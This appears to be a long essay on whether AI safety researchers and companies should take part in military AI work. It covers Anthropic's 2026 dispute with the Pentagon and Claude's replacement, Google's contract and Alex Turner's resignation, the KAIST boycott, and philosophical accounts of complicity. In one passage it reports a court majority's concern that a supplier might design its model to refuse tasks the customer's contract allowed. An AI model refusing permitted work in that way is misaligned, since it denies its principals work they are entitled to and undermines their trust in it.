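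Experts who advise the summits directly are in a different position. Bode and the other members of the commission on responsible military AI put their names to recommendations for those meetings, which gave the summits some respectability. Bode also openly calls for binding law, so someone who reads her work will not conclude that she thinks the summits are enough, but a minister who has only seen the list of commissioners might.

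The accounts of the November conference by the Associated Press, Anews and RBC-Ukraine mention no delegation that cited safety researchers as a reason to avoid a treaty. Defence officials may use that argument in private, but in public it is mostly supporters of a treaty who have drawn on the reputation of experts. Stop Killer Robots told the First Committee that thousands of technology and AI experts supported the calls for a treaty. In August 2026 Guterres and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for binding rules and said that the scientists and engineers developing these systems had themselves raised the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance* (2026) quotes their conclusion that when "the architects of this technology" want limits, states can't remain passive.

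Guterres and Spoljaric cited the alarm of people who build the technology because an outsider's alarm would impress governments less. A legislator who trusts a programme because a safety researcher has joined it is making the same kind of inference. This suggests that what a researcher says in public affects the campaign more than where she works. She could join a military programme and still sign a call for a treaty, much as laboratory scientists criticized SDI while working on it.

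Researchers had a chance to do this in 2026. The deletions from the experts' report in September included references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, all properties that safety researchers work on. Reliability and traceability are also among the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020. Human Rights Watch doesn't say which state asked for each deletion, so the United States may not have asked for these. But it was one of the states that insisted on weakening the text, and a researcher on a Pentagon contract was well placed to ask why armed forces should promise reliable and traceable AI in their own principles but not in a treaty.

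A researcher could also say plainly how little her own work does. Hagmann and colleagues reversed the loss of support for the carbon tax partly by disclosing that the nudge had a small effect, and people went on supporting the nudge. She might tell a newspaper that her method catches some failures in some models, has never been tried on a weapon, and is no reason to do without a law. Her sponsor may dislike this, and her contract would have to allow it.

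## Does refusal change what armed forces get?

A researcher whose sponsor won't let her criticize a programme can still leave it, but her leaving will hardly affect the programme if the sponsor replaces her within a month. Arguments about refusal often just assume that the sponsor will or won't replace her that quickly. The Pentagon had to replace one of its main AI suppliers in 2026, which gives us some evidence about how long replacement takes and what an armed force gets instead.

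### A supplier with two conditions

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepted military work. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of the company's two lawsuits against the government. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms. A Pentagon agency spent eighteen months vetting Anthropic before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

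By January 2026, Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for purposes it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

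The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform called GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mostly because he thought Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

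On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

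The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

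Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile. He said that Claude was replaceable, but if many other vendors could have done the job, he had no need to compel Anthropic to do it. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, pointed out that using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. She also noted that the department kept pursuing a contract after the designation and told the company "we are very close here". This suggests that the department expected replacing Claude to be inconvenient.

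### Seven months to replace Claude

Hegseth's six-month deadline ran out in late August. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth set the deadline, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

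Accounts of those months conflict. Much of the work ran through Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, which the defence company Palantir operates. Michael said everything on Maven had moved "months ago". Several people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude had been part of Maven and was still in use in the last days of September, for intelligence and for operations against Iran. Michael had an obvious reason to make the change sound easy. The BBC's sources included contractors and former officials, some anonymous, and their interests are harder to judge.

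Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove. That seems right, but the difficulty was mostly administrative. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so it never had to fight without a model.

It isn't clear whether the replacements are worse than Claude. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. No independent comparison supports or contradicts him. An anonymous official told Vincent that Claude at home did in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed the government platform, on which staff couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to their email. The remark is therefore little evidence of which model is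 better.

Michael also concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and said its first aim was now to have several. This may be the most lasting effect of Anthropic's refusal. It makes the next refusal weaker, because a company that holds out for limits in 2027 will be one of several suppliers, with competitors' models already installed on the same networks.

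### The terms the Pentagon accepted instead

OpenAI said that its agreement protected Anthropic's two red lines, and it added a third, against leaving high-stakes decisions about people to automated systems. But the wording was much more accommodating. In the part of the contract that OpenAI published, it accepted "all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic had rejected. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

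That last condition matters because Pentagon policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so officials can't get around the limit by loosening them later. Even so, the contract could allow a weapon that met those rules, whereas Anthropic's version would have excluded it whatever the policy said.

OpenAI has an advantage in enforcement. It kept the right to run its own safeguards and involve its engineers, as Boaz Barak stressed in defending the deal, whereas Anthropic had only a promise from a customer it couldn't observe. A loose rule that engineers can check may restrain a military more than a strict one that nobody can. That depends on what the engineers can see and whether OpenAI would act on it during a war.

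Google signed last, in April, and by most accounts secured the weakest limits. Its contract includes a non-binding statement that the Pentagon should not use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Over two months, the Pentagon had moved from a supplier that prohibited these two uses to one that prohibited them with qualifications, and then to one that only advised against them.

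This seems to support the participants' argument about replaceability, since less cautious suppliers replaced a more cautious one. But OpenAI negotiated while the whole industry was watching Anthropic's two limits, and it might not have asked for its own without that attention. There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either of the two purposes. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplies the Pentagon and on what terms, but it may not have changed what the Pentagon does.

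### What the government may do to a company that refuses

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The lawsuits matter beyond Anthropic because few other suppliers will refuse if a government can ruin them for it.

In California, Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its own model. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. But she held that the government's broader measures were unlawful, including the order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the supply chain designation under the law at issue in her court, and the ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even business unrelated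 to the armed forces.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the procurement law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", with or without hostile intent. The majority also decided that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because it advocated AI safety.

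The judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her as denying that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is the kind of risk the law describes.

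By late November the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but it could not enforce the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

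Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. The company still survived comfortably. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale on 19 November. A small company that depended on defence contracts could not have taken the same risk.

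AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to its becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. It applies most strongly to a supplier that interferes with operations once its product is in use. Anthropic, however, had stated its limits in the contract from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

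The Pentagon has also come to describe those limits as broader. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that only two uses were still in dispute by the end of the negotiations. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude, Michael said that it didn't for war or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which leaves open whether it used Claude for other work.

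### What Anthropic gained by having taken part

A critic of participation can see this history as a warning. Anthropic, the AI company best known for caution, was also the first to have an advanced model used in government agencies that handle classified material, according to the BBC. Its presence may have helped make such models seem fit for war. It then gave up one restriction after another until two remained. Forces using Claude reportedly captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Amodei said the next month that the company had never objected to any particular military operation. When Anthropic left, its competitors gained a customer that already depended on models like theirs.

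That account gets the order of events right but gives Anthropic's reputation more credit than the evidence supports. The Pentagon vetted the company for a year and a half. Government customers praised Claude's performance, and Hegseth admired its capabilities. Nobody in the court's account says that the Pentagon chose Claude, or found it easier to defend, because Anthropic worried about safety. The Pentagon would probably also have accepted a less cautious company with an equally good model, perhaps a few months later.

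A defender of participation can reply that Anthropic had something to withhold only because it had taken part. If it had never sold to the Pentagon, its opinion of autonomous weapons would have been one more company statement. Because it was already a supplier, its refusal forced the Pentagon to spend months replacing it and to defend its demands before judges. The refusal also drew support in court from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting for themselves.

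The defender's account fits the events of 2026 better, but Anthropic had less to withhold than it seems. It could not switch Claude off during the dispute, and the Pentagon used Claude against Iran while calling Anthropic a danger to national security. Anthropic also could not have detected a breach of its two limits. It withheld only its permission for two uses. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, the judges wrote that the company's refusal to authorize those uses "contractually" had prompted it, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports.

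It is a little odd that the Pentagon tried so hard to get permission it could have done without. Officials may have wanted to stay within their contracts. Hegseth may have objected to any supplier having a say, as he told Amodei, or he may have wanted to frighten other suppliers, which is close to what Judge Lin found. Under any of these explanations, the Pentagon valued a company's consent apart from its software. Critics of legitimization have always said that researchers' consent is valuable in this way, though they usually mean that it lends respectability, while Hegseth seems to have cared more about obedience.

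If the Pentagon lost respectability by expelling its most safety-conscious supplier, the loss is hard to find. Other large companies signed up afterwards.

### Alex Turner and Google's contract

In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage and is the programme behind today's Maven system. The decision came after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, saying that the company should not be in "the business of war". Press reports the following year said that Palantir had taken over the work and that Anduril, a young weapons company, had also joined the project.

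Also in 2018, Google's AI company DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, signed it personally, as did Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. Google's AI principles of that year ruled out weapons designed to injure people. In February 2025, Hassabis helped announce new principles without that prohibition.

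Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to keep Google from giving the Pentagon an unrestricted contract. He describes the attempt in an article for Transformer, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. This is his own account, written after the attempt failed, and the people he criticizes may remember events differently.

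Turner thought that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, because a few stars drive an AI company's work. He therefore concentrated on Dean, a senior executive who helped lead the company's Gemini models and whose departure he expected to be a disaster for Google. He organized a petition to Dean with about 250 signatures. He also persuaded Dean to support Anthropic publicly by signing a legal brief, while Google itself stayed silent.

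In March the New York Times reported that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, which they remembered for dropping the earlier contract. They worried that Google might sign and then back out again. A history of refusing can make an armed force hesitate years later, even if someone else did the original work without trouble.

Turner wanted Google to limit its military work rather than refuse it all. He wrote a 25-page proposal, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. Its contract terms would forbid bulk profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but would let Google help with work such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on military contracts. Google's cloud business, which sells these contracts, would have two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by no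 more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but the company would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report.

The review body had modest powers and couldn't veto a contract, so it might have failed the usual test for ethics-washing. Turner was relying on embarrassment, and on the body to slow Google down and make its actions more visible if it did something its leaders had pledged not to do.

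Over lunch, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at it, but Turner says the senior staff never gave him their assessment. More than 600 employees signed a separate letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI work. News of the signed contract came out on 27 April, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He left on 9 June, without another job, and knew of one other person who resigned over the deal.

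Google's managers had told Turner that they shared his concerns and that the company would not sign a contract for all lawful uses. After the 2025 revision, Hassabis maintained that Google's principles had not changed. He has argued that the company needs to work with democratic governments, and that being involved lets him help decide when a safety issue comes up. Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which is some evidence that it still turns work down. Turner replies that Hassabis was involved in this contract too, and that it contains no binding concession to the employees who objected.

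That is a fair point about the result, but it doesn't show what anyone tried. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. But it is equally possible that Dean did threaten to resign and Google decided to take the risk. Dean left the company that summer, but no public information establishes that the Pentagon contract was the reason, so his departure doesn't show whether a star's resignation would have changed the contract.

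An employee's refusal affects an armed force only if she is hard for her employer to replace and her employer is hard for the armed force to replace. To use invented numbers, suppose that a star employee's threat to resign had a one in five chance of making Google refuse, and that Google's refusal had a one in five chance of making the Pentagon change its terms. The threat would then have a one in 25 chance of changing the Pentagon's terms. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its model anyway, but he hoped that several large companies might hold out together.

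His resignation may matter more for what it shows about pledges. Turner argues that someone who promises not to support autonomous weapons, and then stays while the company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, teaches everyone that these promises have no force. If several famous signers answer that a general-purpose model isn't a weapon, officials will learn that the signers' objections probably won't get in the way.

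### The boycott of KAIST

Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris that February, two days before Hegseth's deadline, he asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, for a public statement supporting AI companies under government pressure. Russell agreed on stage to seek one from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which organized the conference, and promised a poll of its members. An organizer at first told Turner that the association could not act before the deadline. By Turner's account, neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

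Eight years earlier, AI researchers had succeeded in acting together. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, opened a research centre for AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. In early April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries published a letter announcing a boycott of the whole university. Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, organized it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people in the field, were among those who signed. The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join any project that involved it.

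They asked KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, only to assure them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They didn't ask KAIST to close the centre or give up military research. Shin replied almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research contrary to human dignity. Walsh called off the boycott within a week of the letter.

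The threatened boycott was very effective at getting KAIST to answer. The university competes for international standing and depends on foreign colleagues for visits, joint papers and invitations, and it couldn't replace those colleagues by hiring. The physicists who boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative withheld their labour from an office with plenty of other applicants, whereas Walsh's group threatened to withhold collaboration that only the international research community could provide.

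It is unclear whether the South Korean armed forces got anything less as a result. The signers accepted a written assurance, and no outsider is known to have inspected the centre afterwards. The centre stayed open, and its announced projects included AI for command decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and the tracking and recognition of objects. None of these is an autonomous weapon, but an engineer could use parts of all of them in one. A system that recognized a target and asked a soldier to approve the attack would also be consistent with the assurance, even if the soldier had only ten seconds to decide.

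Shin said that KAIST had never planned to build such weapons. If so, the assurance was easy to give and the boycott prevented nothing at the time. But the university had made a public promise that students or journalists could later hold it to. Hanwha made no such promise in the exchange, and it could employ its own engineers.

### When refusal is expensive for the sponsor

KAIST gave way within days and the Pentagon didn't give way at all, although Anthropic was far more important to the Pentagon than Toby Walsh was to KAIST. This is probably because the Pentagon would have had to concede more. Shin only had to renounce something he said he didn't want, while Hegseth would have had to let a supplier limit what his department could do, after telling the whole department to accept no such limits. A sponsor will put up with a lot of inconvenience to avoid a concession like that, so refusers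 have a better chance when they ask for something small and definite before the sponsor has taken a public position.

The other large factor is the military's dependence on a supplier, which is temporary. Claude was hard to remove because it had become part of Maven and the Pentagon had no second model ready on the same networks. The Pentagon could have made removal easier by hiring two suppliers beforehand, as it does now. A refusal therefore has much more effect in the first months of a technology, when only one or two companies can provide it, than later. The shortage would have lasted only if OpenAI, Google and xAI had all held out too, and OpenAI made a deal within hours.

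Few safety researchers are in Anthropic's position. A university team that declines an AI Forge grant doesn't interrupt any operation, and DARPA can fund the next proposal on its list. A researcher would be hard to bypass if a weapon could not enter service without her team's approval and nobody else had the knowledge or clearance to give it. But under the January strategy, officials can waive any testing requirement that isn't written into law, so Congress would have to write this one into law for her refusal to hinder them.

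## Is it wrong to lend one's name if someone else would?

Suppose a military agency offers a well-known alignment researcher a grant to make targeting software more reliable. If she declines, an equally able colleague will do the same work. She thinks no army should let software choose targets, but she accepts, and the agency puts her name on its website. By the replaceability formula, her technical work makes no difference, because her colleague would have done it. People could agree about every consequence of her choice and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

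### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams published a very similar case in 1973 in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family in a way that is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on the weapons either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal.

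A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce overall, would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious. AE Studio's reply to Rorvig uses much the same reasoning. Williams says the utilitarian's reasoning relies on "negative responsibility", the idea that I am responsible for a worse outcome I knowingly fail to prevent, even when somebody else brings it about.

Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside because, given what other people plan to do, doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from his convictions. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

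Williams doesn't conclude that people must always refuse such bargains. In his second example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers a visitor, Jim, the chance to shoot one and save the rest. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. He leaves open why the two cases differ, but suggests it may matter that the people at risk are in front of Jim rather than hypothetical or far away. If so, the case for taking part in military AI gets stronger as a weapon gets closer to use. If an army asks a researcher to fix software that is already mistaking ambulances for troop carriers, the researcher's position is more like Jim's than George's.

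Williams admits that his examples leave out alternatives, and that this objection applies especially to George. A well-known researcher can usually find other work. Williams also sets aside the effect of George's example on others, because George isn't a public figure. But he accepts that people often treat what someone has done as permission to do it too, depending on how public the act is and the status of the person who did it. The researcher with the grant is famous, so this effect matters much more in her case.

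### A bean from every plate

Jonathan Glover, a philosopher who gives consequences more weight than Williams does, examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else would have taken it. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results.

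He first deals with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one lunch. A week later they have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

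To avoid this absurd conclusion, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that hundredth alone. By this principle, each bandit has still stolen a lunch. The New Statesman (2025) recounts a similar case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and the victims end up in agony.

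Glover contrasts these cases with elections, where a surplus vote doesn't change who wins. If a long list of respected names gradually makes AI weapons seem normal, each name is like a bandit's handful of beans, and the researcher can't say that hers did no harm because nobody would have missed it. But if the only question is whether Congress passes a budget, and Congress would have passed it without her, her name is like a surplus vote. Glover is also inclined to think that small contributions do no harm if they never add up to a noticeable effect, so critics would still need evidence that the list as a whole persuades anyone.

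The stronger excuse is that someone else would do the whole job. Glover replies that the scientist has considered too few consequences. The scientist might have done something more useful elsewhere. Taking the job also makes chemical weapons research more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and a principled refusal may slightly improve the moral climate of science. He could campaign against chemical weapons while working on them, but people would probably think him a hypocrite.

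Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without losing it. He warns that someone who routinely deceives people at work may find it hard not to do so in the rest of his life. This is a reason to be careful with Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's suggestion that researchers who can't avoid military money look for ways to sabotage its aims.

Glover admits that such side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. So Glover could tell George to take the job, whereas Williams would tell him to refuse. Both would probably tell the famous researcher to refuse, though Glover would change his mind if her choice turned out to influence nobody.

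### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks people can be accountable for a harm even if they made no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been just as bad with one fewer. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), a chapter of his book *Complicity*, he holds each airman accountable for the raid, because each intended to play a part in it.

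An airman can be accountable without being a murderer. Peter Levine, in a blog post called *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide. But he says they have a permanent moral connection to the firestorm, which someone at home in Iowa did not have, and that it calls for regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny. An airman who said he didn't care what had happened because he had no effect on the number of deaths would be missing something.

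Under Kutz's standard, the researcher's accountability depends on what she meant to take part in, not on whether a colleague would have replaced her. If she meant to join an effort to put an AI weapon into service, she shares accountability for that effort. She might reply that she joined a research project on reliability and that the army alone is responsible for its plans. This defense is convenient because people can describe their intentions as narrowly as they like, and calling the work "basic research" makes that easier.

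Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm. A researcher who knows from the call for proposals what the software is for would then be to blame even if she doesn't want anyone to use it. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* offers a different account, in which someone can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the institution they serve. This account seems to fit a weapons laboratory's permanent staff better than a professor with a one-year grant.

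### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They disagree with Kutz in two ways. People can be complicit without intending to join in a wrong, as long as they knowingly contribute to it. But the contribution must have at least the potential to help cause the wrong, so intending to take part isn't enough. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame:

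blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether someone acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that what they contributed to was wrong. A bank clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint bears none. Lepora and Goodin also count what people could and should have found out, so a researcher who lends her name to a military agency can't plead ignorance of anything on its public website, though she can plead ignorance of what it kept secret.

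Some invented values illustrate the formula. The researcher chose freely and knew what she was doing, so her responsibility is 1. The wrong has a badness of 0.8, her contribution is 0.1, and she doesn't share the agency's purpose, so her blame is 1 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If a colleague did identical work but half shared the purpose, that would add 0.5 to his blame, for a total of 0.58. Nobody knows how to put these things on a common scale, so the totals mean little. But the example shows that sharing the purpose can add more blame than a small contribution does.

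Whether someone else would have done the same thing affects how a person's contribution to a wrong should be judged. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not easily have happened without it, as when someone smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin. A back-up assassin's contribution is only potentially essential, because he matters only if the first one fails. The researcher's technical work is closer to the back-up assassin's contribution, so the fact that someone else would have done it reduces her blame without removing it.

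Lepora and Goodin also think that contributing to a wrong is sometimes the right thing to do. They discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees, where in 1994 aid agencies fed both innocent people and some of the men who had carried out the genocide. Hugo Slim's review of *On Complicity and Compromise* gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. In such cases, Lepora and Goodin think it is better to admit that one is doing a lesser evil than to claim that good intentions make it no evil at all.

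This justification doesn't help the researcher much. It applies only if her complicity is the only way to achieve some greater good, and she has said that a colleague would do the same work equally well. Being easy to replace reduces her blame, but it also reduces the good she does by taking part. George has a better claim, since he would at least have slowed the research. His poverty might also excuse him. But a review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that someone who is still deciding what to do wants to know whether an act would be justified, not merely whether others would excuse it.

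### The implicated subject

Michael Rothberg, a scholar of memory and literature, uses the term "implicated subjects" for people who are neither perpetrators nor victims. In a passage that Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia quote, he describes them as people in positions "aligned with power and privilege" who are not direct agents of harm. They contribute to or benefit from systems of domination that they neither started nor control. The term describes their position and doesn't imply guilt. People can be implicated in several systems at once, and may be closer to the victims in one than in another.

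Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia apply this idea to all AI researchers, who have benefited from a field that developed with military funding. A researcher who takes the grant is implicated, but so is a colleague who refuses it and still earns a high salary. The idea therefore doesn't settle whether to accept the grant. It concerns what a researcher does with the position she already has, preferably together with others. Rothberg calls for solidarity with the people harmed, which begins with admitting one's own connection to the harm. This assumes that the military programme is part of a system of domination, which people who see the programme as self-defence will reject.

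### Does endorsing differ from contributing?

The fact that someone else would have done the same work may excuse a researcher for much of what she does, since software does the same thing whoever wrote it. Lending her name is different because an endorsement is closer to a statement. If legislators take her name as a sign that the programme is sound, and she doesn't think so or has never looked, she misleads them, and it is no defence that a colleague would have misled them instead.

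Glover discusses a principle from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover tests this principle on weapons research, but it fits endorsement better, because an endorsement can be a lie. If an endorsement is sincere and well informed, whether it is wrong depends on whether the programme is wrong.

An endorsement that reaches nobody is less serious. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, condoning a wrong or keeping company with wrongdoers becomes complicity only if it contributes to the wrong. For example, someone who won't report criminals becomes complicit when the criminals commit another crime because they know that person won't report them. Likewise, lending a name makes a researcher complicit only if it encourages somebody, or at least could.

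A researcher can cancel most of the endorsement her name gives by dissenting publicly. If she says in print that she opposes software that chooses targets, nobody can honestly count her as a supporter of it. But the people who see her name also have to see her objection, and a list of participants on a website won't show it, so a single interview is probably not enough. Still, the scientists who criticized SDI while working on it were taken seriously in Congress, so people inside a programme don't always look as hypocritical as Glover feared.

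Dissent does much less to change a researcher's part in the work itself. For Kutz, a researcher who dissents would still be taking part, and for Lepora and Goodin, she would still be making the same technical contribution, though she would not share the purpose. George, for example, could regularly denounce chemical weapons while still helping to develop them.

### Clean hands

Critics of refusal say that refusers avoid complicity themselves but leave other people to suffer the consequences. Suppose the colleague who would replace the researcher is slightly less careful, and his version of the software mistakes ambulances for troop carriers a little more often. People will die who would have lived if she had taken the grant. She can tell their families that she had no part in it, but they have no reason to care. Williams himself says that the captives in Jim's story quite properly have no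 interest in Jim's integrity. And if Rothberg is right, she was already implicated before she turned down the grant.

Glover thinks that people who put their own purity first are possessive about virtue. He illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose one good deed was giving a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her to escape too, she kicks them away, saying that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen others, even though he thinks the man decided wrongly. He is less impressed by a man who has read Williams and explains that he must refuse to preserve his integrity.

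Williams had already answered the charge that such refusals are squeamish. People who accuse the refuser of this treat his revulsion as an unpleasant feeling that he ought to put up with for the sake of others. But to him it expresses a judgement that the act is wrong, and calling him self-indulgent doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. Also, if people always have a duty to accept a job when their replacement would be worse, an employer can recruit its opponents just by threatening to hire someone reckless.

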